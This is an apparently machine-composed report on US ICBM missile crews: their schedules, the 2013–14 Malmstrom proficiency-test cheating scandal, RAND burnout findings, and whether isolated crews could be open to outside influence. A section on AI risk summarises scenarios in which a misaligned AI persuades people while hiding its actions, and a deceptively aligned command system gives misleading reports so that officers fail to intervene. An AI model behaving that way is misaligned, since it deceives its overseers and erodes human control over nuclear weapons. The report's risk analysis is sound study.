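# Missile crew morale, isolation and grievance as openings for outside influence

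## Missile crews, their work and the question of outside influence

The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos under the northern Great Plains. Each can carry a nuclear warhead more than 6,000 miles. Pairs of young Air Force officers, known as missileers, watch over the missiles day and night from underground control rooms. The job combines enormous responsibility with long stretches of routine, in remote country with hard winters. Official reviews since 2013 have described many missileers as tired, bored or resentful of their leaders.

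Someone who is bored, cut off and aggrieved may welcome a sympathetic outsider, who could be a foreign agent, an online acquaintance or, now, an AI companion, meaning a chatbot that a person uses for a continuing personal relationship. Missileers may or may not be unusually open to such contact, and even if they are, it would not necessarily affect nuclear safety.

### Who the missileers are

Missileers are typically in their mid-twenties, and the missile field is usually their first assignment. The Air Force assigns many officers to the field who were not drawn to it, as Caldwell acknowledges in *Inside the capsule*, an official account of the work at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

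In 2014 a missile officer's tour lasted four years. Afterward, 30 to 40 percent moved to other careers, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the country's ICBMs and nuclear bombers. The crew force therefore stayed very young. Even the instructors, evaluators and flight commanders were in their first four years of service, and a squadron had no layer of leadership between them and its two senior officers. Air Force Times' *Air Force outlines plans for a more senior nuke force* (2016) quoted an official who said that relying on lieutenants had "created some problems". In late 2014 the Air Force began replacing the four-year tour with a "3+3" model, in which officers spend three years learning the weapon system, then three more teaching and supervising, probably at a different base.

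The crews belong to 20th Air Force, which operates the ICBMs and has one wing each at Malmstrom, at Minot in North Dakota and at F. E. Warren in Wyoming. *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014), a RAND Corporation study, describes how the wings are organized. Each wing has three missile squadrons, and each squadron staffs five launch control centers, the underground capsules from which crews monitor the missiles. Buried cables connect each capsule to ten silos in the surrounding countryside. The three wings therefore have 45 capsules and 450 silos. Two officers staff each capsule, which accounts for the 90 people that the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, counted going underground every day in 2014.

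All 450 silos had missiles assigned to them then. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Minuteman III (LGM-30G)* page now lists 400 missiles at the same three bases, but the cut barely changed the crews' work. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, still counts 450 active silos, which the Air Force plans to replace one for one when the Sentinel missile succeeds Minuteman. Each wing still has 15 capsules, so about as many officers are underground at any given moment as in 2014.

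### How an alert passes

An alert is a shift in a capsule, traditionally 24 hours long. The capsule is about 60 feet underground, behind a blast door. Guards, a cook and a facility manager work and sleep above it in a fenced building that looks like a ranch house.

In the winter of 2012 to 2013, when Hardison and colleagues did their research, an alert began with a morning briefing on base and a drive of half an hour to three hours. The crew then relieved its predecessors, stayed below for 24 hours and drove home. An alert took about 32 hours, or 48 with the compulsory rest afterward, and the Air Force expected eight a month. Classroom sessions, a test and a simulator exercise filled part of the time between. Not everyone sustains eight alerts a month. A lieutenant at Warren told Jean (2025), in *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker*, that he had done over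 300 alerts in five years, or about five a month.

The pandemic led crews to go out for two weeks at a time, and later for one. Seaton explains in *Transition through innovation* that the wings afterward settled on different versions of a schedule with one week in the field every three weeks. Crews can still work 24-hour alerts during the longer trip. A squadron commander at F.E. Warren Air Force Base described four crew members on site at once, taking turns below and using their time above ground to exercise, study or train with the guards. A missileer on this schedule therefore spends longer away from home at a stretch, but has more company.

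Accounts differ on how crews spend their 24 hours on duty. The Center for Public Integrity wrote of "unremitting boredom" in a posting that demands vigilance but almost no activity, where officers could watch television, read or study between checklists. Hardison and colleagues stressed unpredictable alarms and exercises, which came often enough to spoil sleep. One officer may sleep while the other watches, but many tasks need both awake. In the capsule that Jean visited, only a thin curtain separated the bunk from the console and its alarms. Both descriptions are probably right. Chapman (2017), in *Missileer*, a history of the profession by a missile officer, calls the combination of inaction and constant readiness a "fundamental frustration" of the job since the 1950s.

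The crew is also out of touch, because personal phones and computers stay above ground. First Lieutenant Eian Castonguay told Caldwell that he missed the news of his niece's birth while on alert. The Department of Defense's *Underground Missile Dwellers*, which follows one shift at Warren in 2018, ends with another lieutenant learning, when he comes back up, that his sister has had a son.

### What one officer can and cannot do

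The Air Force tries to keep unsuitable people out of the capsule through the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which certifies, monitors and can suspend anyone who works with nuclear weapons. Certification starts with a review of personnel, security and medical records and an interview with the officer's commander. After that, missileers must report problems in themselves and their colleagues, and doctors and commanders continue to monitor them. Suspension is common, often for something as minor as a scan for a sore knee or a new prescription, and the officer may be back within hours. Removal is rarer. The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on a Defense Science Board report, put it at around 310 people across three services in 2007, or 1.83 percent of the nuclear workforce. The program is meant to detect diminished reliability, and Hardison and colleagues note that its designers never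 meant it to stop everything that might lead to carelessness or malice. A healthy, competent officer who is confiding in a stranger may show no sign that a medical or personnel review would detect.

A missile launch requires an order from the president, which reaches the capsule as a message that the crew must authenticate, and more than one officer to carry it out. This safeguard does not depend on judging anyone's character. *Missileer Training* (Kuyumjian, 2021) describes the pairing of officers as a "buddy-system". Even a missileer whom an outsider had completely won over could not launch a missile alone.

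Less dramatic possibilities remain, and they fall into five broad classes:

- **Disclosure:** telling an outsider something that should stay inside the force.
- **Neglect:** skipping duties or doing them badly.
- **Refusal:** declining to serve, or to carry out a valid order.
- **Misreporting:** giving a false account of equipment, a test or a colleague.
- **Influence on colleagues:** passing on an attitude or a habit to other crew members.

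Having two officers on duty guards well against a forbidden act by one of them. It is less effective against an omission that both have come to tolerate, and it doesn't cover a conversation at home. Missileers have also misreported and spread bad habits without any outsider's involvement. At Malmstrom, dozens of lieutenants shared the answers to their proficiency tests.

Unlike the other risks, refusal makes a launch less likely. It weakens deterrence, which depends on an adversary believing that the crews will act. The Air Force already expects some officers to have doubts. It requires "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty" and, according to the Center for Public Integrity, generally refers those who lose it to chaplains, lawyers or mental health clinicians.

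### Low morale and the conditions people confuse with it

The argument about influence depends on distinguishing several conditions that writers on the missile force tend to conflate. Morale is a person's or group's confidence in the work, its purpose and its leaders. Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting something to engage with and not finding it. Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of being ineffective at work. A grievance is a person's belief that the organization has treated them unfairly.

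Isolation can mean a remote posting, confinement on duty or a lack of close ties. Minot is remote, an eight-hour drive from Minneapolis, the nearest large city. A missileer on alert is confined to a capsule but is never alone, and may be with a friend. Hardison and colleagues worried more about loneliness among the missile cooks. Each typically spends four days as the only cook on a site, often on a first enlistment and with no mentor in the trade nearby.

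Castonguay spoke of the mission with pride despite the monotony and confinement of his job. He called it "very repetitive" and was cut off enough to miss a family birth, yet he described the repetition as the point of the work. An Air Force public affairs office published the interview and was unlikely to choose someone disgruntled, but his account is plausible. Hardison and colleagues, who had no such incentive to pick contented people, found something similar. Missile operators as a group scored in the range for burnout, while the overwhelming majority of the people in the study seemed to care about the mission and their coworkers.

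Receptiveness is readiness to welcome contact. A receptive person may enjoy talking to a stranger without believing what the stranger says, and may believe it without doing what the stranger asks. Evidence that lonely people take to chatbots is therefore only loosely relevant to an officer who is bored but has a spouse at home and a crew partner he likes.

### Why people who study AI risk ask about crews

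Governments seem inclined to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must not replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the decision to a machine. If that is right, anyone who wanted to use AI to affect these weapons would have to work at least partly through people, and so would a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend).

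The idea appears in general form in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 Scientific American essay by the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer. Vermeer's team asked what an AI would need to exterminate humanity and identified four requirements: the objective of doing so, control over physical systems such as those that launch nuclear weapons, the ability to persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and the capacity to carry on without people. The team also concluded that even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors. Vermeer does not say which people the AI would need to persuade.

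Writers on nuclear command mostly consider AI inside the command system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical command system with deceptive alignment, one that appears to comply with its operators' wishes while its internal processes favor something else. Such a system could produce harmless-looking justifications and misleading reports about its own state, so that the officers supervising it would fail to step in. In this scenario, AI influences people in the nuclear chain through their own equipment. Advisers to NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, had a related concern that a "human in the loop" may be necessary but not sufficient if AI corrupts the information the human relies on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 roundtable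 at which more than 60 specialists sorted the ways AI might enter the nuclear enterprise into eight categories. These range from weapons research and maintenance to early warning and launch authority, and none covers a chatbot on an officer's own phone.

The closest published discussion of an outside approach by a state or a criminal is a commentary by Baig, a researcher at the Centre for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad. After someone used an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to solicit information from his counterparts, Baig asked what might follow if the targets were senior officials with access to nuclear controls. Impersonation aimed at senior officials is very different from befriending a lieutenant on a missile crew in Montana.

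Published scenarios in which an outside AI cultivates a missile crew member are hard to find. Specialists may have considered the idea and thought it far-fetched, since one officer cannot launch anything alone. Or they may have missed it because some study nuclear command systems and others study chatbots, and few study both. The lack of published scenarios is weak evidence either way, so the idea has to be judged on the plausibility of its parts.

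### The argument in five links

Spelled out, the worry is a chain of five claims:

1. Missile crews are unusually disaffected.
2. Disaffection or isolation makes people more receptive to an attentive outsider.
3. Such an outsider, human or AI, can reach them.
4. The contact can change what they do, and not only how they feel.
5. The changed conduct matters despite the safeguards.

A chain like this is weaker than it sounds. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole would hold about one time in three. At 50 percent each, it would hold about 3 percent of the time. (These figures are only there to show the arithmetic.)

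Still, outside influence can be a concern without the claims about disaffection and receptiveness, which would make missileers a special case, because a contented officer can also fall under someone's influence. An outsider would also need only one missileer, and surveys of average morale provide little information about the unhappiest officer in a squadron.

The evidence for disaffection among missile crews includes an official investigation, surveys, focus groups and disciplinary statistics. It is harder to show that the crews are unusually disaffected. Hardison and colleagues found higher rates of some problem behaviors in 20th Air Force than in the Air Force as a whole, but they could not rule out that a different mix of people or stricter enforcement explained the gap. A fair comparison would compare missileers with other lieutenants of the same age. Much of this evidence also predates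 the reforms that began in 2014.

Whether loneliness, boredom and resentment make people receptive to outside influence is a question for psychological experiments. Experiments can isolate a cause, which no survey of the missile force could do, but their subjects have not been through the Air Force's screening and do not work on missile crews.

Whether outside contact can reach the crews depends on rules about devices and on how missileers spend their time. Confinement and monotony are worst in the capsule, but missileers cannot use a chatbot on a personal phone there, which partly weakens the argument that these conditions open crews to outside influence. However, eight 24-hour alerts a month take up only 192 hours, roughly a quarter of the month. For most of the remaining time, a missileer on that schedule was about as reachable as anyone else with a phone.

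The evidence on whether outside contact affects conduct comes from case records of nuclear staff and outsiders, and from trials of AI companions and persuasive chatbots. The case records involve the relevant people and real consequences, but investigators hear mainly about contacts that went wrong, so the records cannot show how often contact does no harm. The trials can compare people who had the contact with people who did not, but they usually measure feelings or opinions, and a change in either does not show that someone would breach their duty.

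The last claim depends on the launch safeguards and on what past lapses have led to. In 2007 personnel at Minot loaded several nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber without realizing it, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. The cause was a failure to check, with no outside influence involved. The Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff lost their jobs after that and a second mishap, the mistaken shipment of nuclear weapon components to Taiwan. Neither lapse involved a missile crew on alert, and neither set off a weapon. They show that neglect can get through several layers of checks and have serious consequences even without a launch.

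## What investigators found in the Malmstrom cheating case

In August 2013 the Air Force Office of Special Investigations began looking into a drug case centered on two young officers with administrative jobs at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They had exchanged messages about ecstasy, amphetamines and synthetic drugs with 11 other officers, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Those officers served at six bases in the United States and England, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). Two of the 11 were on missile crews at Malmstrom and one was on a crew at Warren. When agents searched phones from Malmstrom, they found answers to missileers' monthly proficiency tests.

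Investigators discovered the cheating by accident, without help from the officers' supervisors or the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The discovery led to an unusually detailed official account of how missile crews saw their leaders and how misconduct spread among them for two years without anyone reporting it.

### From 34 officers to 100

Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James announced on January 15, 2014, that a Malmstrom officer had sent test answers to 16 others (Department of Defense, 2014). The Air Force then approached the base's entire missile crew force, and 17 more officers admitted at least knowing about the cheating. It took all 34 off alert duty and suspended their security clearances.

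Two weeks later the total was 92. Those still on duty at Malmstrom went from eight alerts a month to ten, with help from staff officers. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, had by then asked Lieutenant General James Holmes to find out what had happened and why. Holmes was a former fighter pilot and second in command of the Air Force's training organization. His team visited the three missile bases and Vandenberg in California, where missileers train, and finished a 268-page report on February 26.

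Wilson and James presented the results on March 27, in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The Air Force had initially dated the cheating to August and September 2013, but forensic work on the phones showed possible cheating from as early as November 2011 until November 2013. Some officers had cheated once and others many times. One message contained a photograph of a classified test answer, though Wilson said this had never put the weapons' safety or security at risk.

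Four junior officers were at the center of the case. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that investigators called them "the librarians" but never managed to interview them, because all four had hired lawyers at the outset. As a result, their motives are the least known in the case. Accounts of their other offenses differ. Wilson said that three of the four were also under investigation for drugs. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis by an Air Force lieutenant colonel who worked from Holmes's report, states that three shared classified material and only one used drugs.

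On the day of the briefing, the commander of 20th Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom: the head of the operations group and his deputy, four squadron commanders, two squadron directors of operations and the officer in charge of evaluation standards. None had taken part in the cheating, but Wilson said they should have known what their crews were doing. The wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. Nobody above the wing lost their job over the cheating, though the general who had led 20th Air Force for much of the period had already left the post for other reasons.

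Most of the junior officers kept their careers, at least at first. By February 2015, according to *A year later* (Lowther, 2015), 16 had received nonjudicial punishment, with a reprimand and loss of pay. Most of the others received milder administrative penalties. One had left the Air Force before it could act, and four cases were still open.

### How many officers took part

Published accounts give at least six different totals. They mostly agree once it is clear what each one counts.

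| Officers | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| 34 | The first announcement, on January 15 |
| 92 | Officers under investigation on January 30, for cheating or for knowing about it |
| 98 | Officers OSI had linked to the case when Holmes did his review |
| 88 | Cases OSI handed to Holmes, after keeping ten that involved possible crimes |
| 79 | Cases in which Holmes found the allegations substantiated |
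| 100 | Everyone investigators had linked to the case by March 27 |

Holmes cleared the other nine of his 88. After he finished, two more officers came under investigation and OSI's share fell from ten cases to nine, which left 91 with Air Force commanders. Subtracting the nine Holmes cleared gives the 82 who, in Burns's account, faced discipline. The Associated Press also wrote of 91 officers, but it seems to have reached that number by subtracting the nine cleared officers from all 100 investigated.

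Malmstrom had about 190 missileers in January 2014, so the investigation involved just over half of them, and the cases against about 42 percent were substantiated. These shares are probably a little high because officers came and went over the two years, so more than 190 people must have served on the crews.

Nor did everyone do the same thing. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives Holmes's breakdown of the 79:

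- 28 both sent and received answers.
- 4 only sent them.
- 30 only received them.
- 9 asked for answers and got them.
- 3 asked and got nothing.
- 5 knew and did not report it.

In all, 67 officers received test material and 32 sent it. Four people did most to keep the cheating going, and Wilson emphasized their role, telling reporters that the scandal might have happened at another base instead if they had been there. Fujii-Takamoto thinks the number of other cases is evidence against blaming a few bad officers. The breakdown of senders and recipients supports him, because even if the four were necessary for cheating on this scale, they needed dozens of willing colleagues.

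### Why officers who could pass still cheated

The pass mark was 90 percent. Lowther, who was on Holmes's team, writes that nobody cheated to pass, and the results of a retest are consistent with his claim. In January 2014 the Air Force gave 472 missile officers from all three wings a new proficiency exam at short notice, and 95.6 percent passed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. Wilson put the average score at 95 percent. A typical missileer working honestly would thus pass comfortably but miss a few points, which the shared answers made up.

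The scores mattered because commanders used them to decide who got ahead. James had visited the bases in January and talked to small groups of airmen without their superiors present. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room* (2014), she said that scores were the main, and sometimes the only, difference between those who were promoted and those who were not. Fujii-Takamoto explains that a test could matter so much because mistakes and exam marks are visible, whereas nothing happens during a successful alert that would let a commander tell an excellent crew from an adequate one.

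For missileers, career advancement largely meant spending less time in the capsule. An independent review of the nuclear forces for the Department of Defense (2014), led by two retired senior officers, found that moving from a regular crew to an instructor's job cut an officer's alerts from eight a month to two. Crews worked hard to excel so that they could serve fewer alerts. The reviewers contrasted this with pilots, who generally want as much flying time as they can get. The cheating was therefore careerist, but it also had something to do with how little people liked the work.

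Holmes traced the pressure to senior leaders, who had long told the missile force that "perfection is the standard", a goal he called unrealistic. Commanders at every level feared that failing an inspection could end their careers, so they supervised details they should have left to their crews. Wilson gave the example of a lieutenant or captain at a missile site who would not make a routine decision without phoning a squadron or group commander for permission. Training also suffered, because crews came to see each practice session as one more exam and hid weaknesses that felt dangerous to admit.

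The squadrons' lack of middle ranks also distanced commanders from crews. Commanders had usually spent 10 to 14 years away from missiles before returning to lead, and they mainly handled administration while lieutenants and captains ran daily operations. According to Fujii-Takamoto's summary of the report, this distance left crew members loyal to one another rather than to their leaders or the organization.

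Loyalty of that kind made it easier to see cheating as help. Missileers work in pairs underground, but they took the tests alone. Experienced crew commanders and new deputies took the same exam, and the commanders felt they should look after their deputies. Some instructors at Vandenberg had led students to expect help with tests once they reached a missile base. Senior officers at the wings took each test together beforehand to check that it was fair, which looked to the crews like the officers were helping each other. Many leaders stayed away from the classroom because they thought they would disrupt the test, and people could have phones in the testing area.

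This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. It comes largely from people who had reason to blame the system, and one reporter told Wilson that the talk of perfection sounded "almost like an excuse". More importantly, the pressure made cheating attractive but can't explain who gave in, because everyone at Malmstrom took the same tests under the same commanders and roughly half of them never came under investigation.

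### What crews told Holmes's team

The investigators held a focus group with 15 trainees at Vandenberg, and none of them wanted to be a missileer. The sample is small, and anyone who did want the job may have found it awkward to say so in front of the group. But these trainees had not yet pulled an alert, so they could not have been put off by the capsule, the winters or a bad commander. Any low morale they took to their first base had begun before the job did, perhaps with the assignment itself or with the job's reputation.

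The team also surveyed missile officers, and 60.2 percent of those who responded agreed at least to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behavior. Another 10.4 percent declined to answer the question. One missileer called the leaders "just another generation of cheaters". Another, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, said you talk yourself into things you would not normally do because you see compromises all around you and leaders who tolerate them.

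Holmes nevertheless concluded that no commander had known about the specific forms of cheating at Malmstrom. Wilson went further, telling reporters that the leaders were not aware of it "in any way, shape or form". Colonel Stanley complained in his resignation letter that not one airman had told a superior.

These accounts can be reconciled, though not easily, because "improper behavior" is a broad phrase. A squadron commander could know that crews helped each other with tests without knowing about text messages or a photographed classified answer. Some respondents may also have been guessing or spreading the blame. Many leaders probably did know in a general way, because they had once been lieutenants in the same system. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, pointed out to the Associated Press that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, who had probably picked up the habits they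 found when they arrived.

If that is right, the cheating probably did not stop at Malmstrom. Holmes's team found no evidence of it at Minot or Warren, though it did find similar attitudes to testing there. Malmstrom's crews had less confidence than the others in the honesty and fairness of their tests, but they answered after the scandal had broken at their own base. Agents also had phones to examine at Malmstrom, while investigators at the other bases held focus groups, and Wilson had every crew member asked about compromised test material. Nobody reported any. Several reporters at the March briefing reasonably found this unconvincing. Malmstrom's missileers had kept quiet for two years, and the 17 who owned up did so only after the Air Force had found the messages, so the lack of reports from the other bases is weak evidence that nobody cheated there.

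### Reason's model, and what Holmes left out

Holmes organized his findings around a theory of accidents by the psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) argued that several recent disasters had begun with human failures long before anyone could see an emergency. Each failure was necessary for the disaster, but none was enough to cause it alone. Reason is known for comparing an organization's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Usually another slice covers a hole, but occasionally the holes line up and a hazard gets through them all.

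Under this model, the focus at Malmstrom shifts from the officer who sent the message to the conditions that had built up around him: the demand for perfect scores, a lack of mid-ranking officers, absent supervisors, unclear rules about helping, and phones in the testing area. This approach is practical for an organization, which can fix such conditions without first having to find people of better character. The Air Force soon stopped recording scores and marked the tests pass or fail.

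The theory fits cheating less neatly than it fits a crash, because no flight crew wants to crash, whereas these officers wanted the answers and knew the rules. It can also leave open how far back to look for causes. Fujii-Takamoto argues that Holmes stopped too soon, blaming the missile force's senior leaders for its culture and overlooking nearly 25 years of neglect by the Air Force as a whole. In 1992 the service disbanded the powerful Strategic Air Command, which had run the missile force during the Cold War. It moved the missiles to a command focused mostly on conventional airpower, then a year later to one focused mostly on space. It merged the missile and space careers, cut headquarters posts for missile specialists, and spent the years after 2001 on wars in which missileers had no part.

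Lowther tells much the same story, although he had been one of Holmes's investigators. He recalls that ambitious officers under the space command heard that "if you're not in space, you're not in the race". He adds that repeated staff cuts left fewer people to pass inspections, which then became tougher after the nuclear mishaps of 2007 and 2008. Many current and former officers told him that this had helped motivate the cheating.

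The history helps explain why missileers felt unvalued, but it explains less well why the scandal happened where and when it did. All three wings lived through the same neglect, and Fujii-Takamoto had no new evidence from the crews with which to compare them. In early 2014 the Navy was also dealing with a cheating case, among sailors who trained nuclear reactor operators in Charleston, South Carolina. The independent review found the two cases remarkably alike, even though the settings had little in common. In both, an exam meant to check competence could now decide a career, and people did not believe it measured anything important. The sailors had moved to Charleston with their families, and some had bought homes there. The comparison suggests that high-stakes testing can produce this kind of cheating without a remote posting, a capsule or the missile force's particular history.

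### What the case suggests about outside influence

No foreign agent, online friend or other outsider appears in the published findings on the cheating. The drug inquiry is slightly more relevant because the messages linked missileers to officers at a distant base, outside their chain of command. But those officers were also in the Air Force, and the public record does not show who approached whom. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about outside influence, and mainly shows what misconduct can stay hidden.

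At least 79 missileers kept quiet about the cheating despite their duty under the PRP to report it. In 2013, according to the Center for Public Integrity, the Air Force decertified fewer than 30 officers in its most sensitive bomber and missile jobs. By the end of January 2014, it had temporarily decertified 92 at Malmstrom alone. The independent review judged that the program no longer served its purpose. Commanders kept up needless paperwork to protect themselves from inspectors rather than to judge whether their people were fit for duty.

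Inspections did not catch the cheating either. Malmstrom earned an "excellent" rating in a readiness inspection in November 2013, the last month in which investigators found signs of cheating. The rating and the retest offer some reassurance that the crews could do their jobs, but none that their superiors knew what crew members were doing with their phones. If two years of messages among dozens of officers could escape notice, one missileer's private conversations with a stranger or a chatbot surely could.

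The case can be read as showing an opening for outside influence. Hardison and colleagues had already found many crew members burned out, and Holmes's team met people who feared and distrusted their leaders. Lowther told Burns of a widespread feeling among crews that "you don't want to be there", partly because nobody seemed to value the mission. A missileer who felt this way might welcome a listener who took an interest, and his colleagues would be used to not reporting things.

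The same facts can also be read as evidence of a barrier to outside influence. These officers were alienated from their commanders, but they turned to each other when the job became oppressive, and the test answers they traded were useful only to people taking the same tests. Most of them were trying to succeed in the Air Force, not to harm it. James worried that a "wingmen culture" of looking after one another had led people into bad choices, but that culture rested on shared work and risk, which a stranger would lack. An officer with close friends on the crew force also has less need for sympathy from outsiders.

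Taken alone, this case seems to favor the view that missileers' close ties act as a barrier to strangers. The record shows them trusting colleagues a great deal but contains no example of them trusting an outsider. This evidence is limited because Holmes's job was to examine the tests, the training and the leadership, which gave him little reason to look into the crews' friendships outside the force. His findings also describe the crews as a group, so they don't rule out that some members lacked close ties to their colleagues.

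Peer loyalty would offer less protection if an outsider had already won over a member of the crew force. As far as Holmes could establish, 30 of the 79 officers did nothing worse than receive material from someone they knew. They did not report it, and apparently neither did anyone else. A popular lieutenant could pass on a bad idea without having to overcome the indifference that crews show to strangers.

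## What surveys and focus groups found about morale and isolation

In the winter of 2012 to 2013, while missileers at Malmstrom were still trading test answers undetected, Hardison and colleagues visited all three missile bases to ask people how they felt about their work. Their study is the most detailed public account of missile crews' morale, but only 13 of the participants were missileers. The Air Force's own surveys were much larger and suggested a milder problem, but the Air Force released little more than summaries of them.

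### Why the Air Force asked, and whom RAND reached

Major General Michael Carey, then the commander of 20th Air Force, requested the study. In November 2012 he told the Air Force's chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, that misconduct in his organization was out of line with the rest of the service, according to CBS News' *Troubles with U.S. nuke program run deep*, an Associated Press story about a draft of the study. Welsh gave RAND 90 days for the work. The Air Force fired Carey in October 2013 over alleged misconduct that officials linked to alcohol.

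Hardison and colleagues begin their report with the dangers of sabotage, unauthorized access and human error around nuclear weapons. These dangers were a reason to study the missile force, but the researchers did not investigate them. They thought misconduct might be high because the force was young, its commanders punished people more readily, or its members were under strain, but they only had time to look into the strain.

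The researchers held ten focus groups at each base, divided by occupation and, in some jobs, by rank, so that people would not have to complain in front of their supervisors. A total of 112 service members and 15 spouses took part. Each session lasted about 90 minutes and began with open questions, such as what people worried about at work. The group filled in a questionnaire about specific problems only after this discussion, so the researchers heard unprompted complaints before suggesting any. They sorted the comments into more than 60 topics and then into 12 themes, and a second researcher independently coded a random sample as a check.

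The 13 missileers, about four per base, came from a crew force of nearly 500. They were lieutenants and captains with at least a year in the missile field, and none was a flight commander. All volunteered at short notice. At Warren, the invitations went out the day before the first sessions.

The researchers acknowledge that unhappy people may have been more likely to volunteer. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction, since officers on alert could not attend and frightened officers might have stayed away. The first bias is probably larger, because people with a complaint have more reason to give up 90 minutes.

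### What a burnout score of 4.4 means

The missileers were burned out, which was the finding that made the news. They averaged 4.4 on a ten-item scale by the psychologist Malach-Pines, where an average of 4 or more counts as burnout. The scale asks people to rate, from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"), how often they feel tired, disappointed with people, hopeless, trapped, helpless, depressed, physically weak or sickly, worthless or like a failure, and "I've had it", and how often they have difficulty sleeping, when they think about their work overall.

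On this scale, 4 means "sometimes" and 5 means "often", so the typical missileer in the study had these feelings a little more than sometimes. That is less severe than the word "burnout" suggests, but it is still bad because the feelings listed include hopelessness and worthlessness.

The average doesn't separate fatigue from other feelings, so some of what the scale picked up may have been plain fatigue. Two of the ten items are about tiredness and sleep, and a 24-hour shift would raise even cheerful people's scores on both. If the missileers averaged 6 on those two items, their average on the other eight would be 4.0, right at the threshold. They did report sleeping badly, both at the missile sites and on their days off.

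The Malach-Pines scale gives a single burnout score, which correlates highly with the exhaustion score on the longer Maslach Burnout Inventory. The Maslach inventory also scores cynicism and ineffectiveness separately. Cynicism would probably matter more than exhaustion to an officer's openness to outside influence, but the Malach-Pines score is a poor measure of it.

With only 13 people, a few individuals could also have changed the result substantially. Two officers who answered "always" to every item would raise a group average from 3.9 to 4.4. The published averages do not rule out this extreme case.

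Like missileers, junior security guards and missile cooks were above the threshold; they also averaged 4.4. But missileers had the highest score of any group, 5.8 out of 7, when asked simply how stressful their job was.

### Missileers and security lieutenants at the same bases

Hardison and colleagues had no comparison group from elsewhere in the Air Force, and they recommended that any future survey include one. They did hold separate focus groups for 11 security forces lieutenants, who worked in the same missile fields and the same winter weather.

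| Average answer | Missileers (13) | Security lieutenants (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| How stressful is your job? (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| I enjoy my job | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| I wish I had a different job in the Air Force | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| My job is important | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| I am often really bored on the job | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| I don't get enough sleep at the missile site | 4.2 | 2.4 |
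| It would be bad to tell my supervisor what bothers me about the job | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| I feel I have to be perfect on the job | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| We are understaffed | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| I work more hours than most airmen | 3.8 | 4.5 |

*Except in the first two rows, answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).*

Missileers and security lieutenants gave the same answers about staffing and the pressure to be perfect, and the security lieutenants were more convinced that they worked long hours. Yet the security lieutenants mostly liked their jobs, while the missileers mostly did not. Remote bases, hard winters, overwork and perfectionism therefore do not seem enough to explain the missileers' unhappiness, since the security lieutenants faced them too.

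The largest differences were in sleep, enjoyment of the work, the wish for another job and the fear of speaking up. Any of these could be a cause of burnout or a result of it. The groups are tiny, and the security lieutenants may have been more enthusiastic about their career field to begin with. Even so, the comparison holds rank and place roughly constant, which the better-known misconduct statistics do not, and it supports the claim that missileers were worse off than similar people nearby.

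### Remote bases, confinement and boredom

Respondents to the questionnaire also rated how much various things bothered them, from 1 ("doesn't bother me at all") to 5 ("bothers me a lot"). Having to live near the base scored 3.8 among missileers and 4.2 among spouses. It scored only 1.7 among the facility managers, the enlisted people who run the buildings above the capsules.

Facility managers spend days at a time at the same remote sites, but all of them had volunteered for the job. They were also more experienced, and some may have moved north because they like to hunt and fish. Their answers suggest that remoteness is much harder on people who did not choose it.

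A direct test of isolation's effect would compare Minot with Warren, which is 90 minutes from Denver. The researchers did not publish results by base because the groups were so small that readers might have identified participants, but they noted that the main themes were very similar at all three bases. CBS News quoted the Defense Science Board, a group of Pentagon advisers, which thought the climate was a poor explanation for Minot's trouble keeping maintenance and security staff. "Minot weather has always been Minot weather," the board wrote in 2013. It blamed leaders' slow response to complaints and a newer belief that the posting hurt careers.

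The condition of the capsule bothered missileers more than being confined in it. Working in cramped spaces scored 3.1, roughly "a little", whereas poor air scored 4.2 and broken equipment 4.5. Participants described dirty carpets on the floor and ceiling, and a radon study whose results they had not heard. These complaints are about neglect, and an employer could fix most of the problems without changing the length of an alert.

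Hardison and colleagues note in their summary of the study that participants compared duty at the missile sites to a deployment. The separation was hardest on the people at home. Thirteen of the 15 spouses wrote about it unprompted, compared with two of the 13 missileers. One spouse said that her children said goodbye to their father "more than anything". Another said she couldn't reach her husband in the field because cell service was poor.

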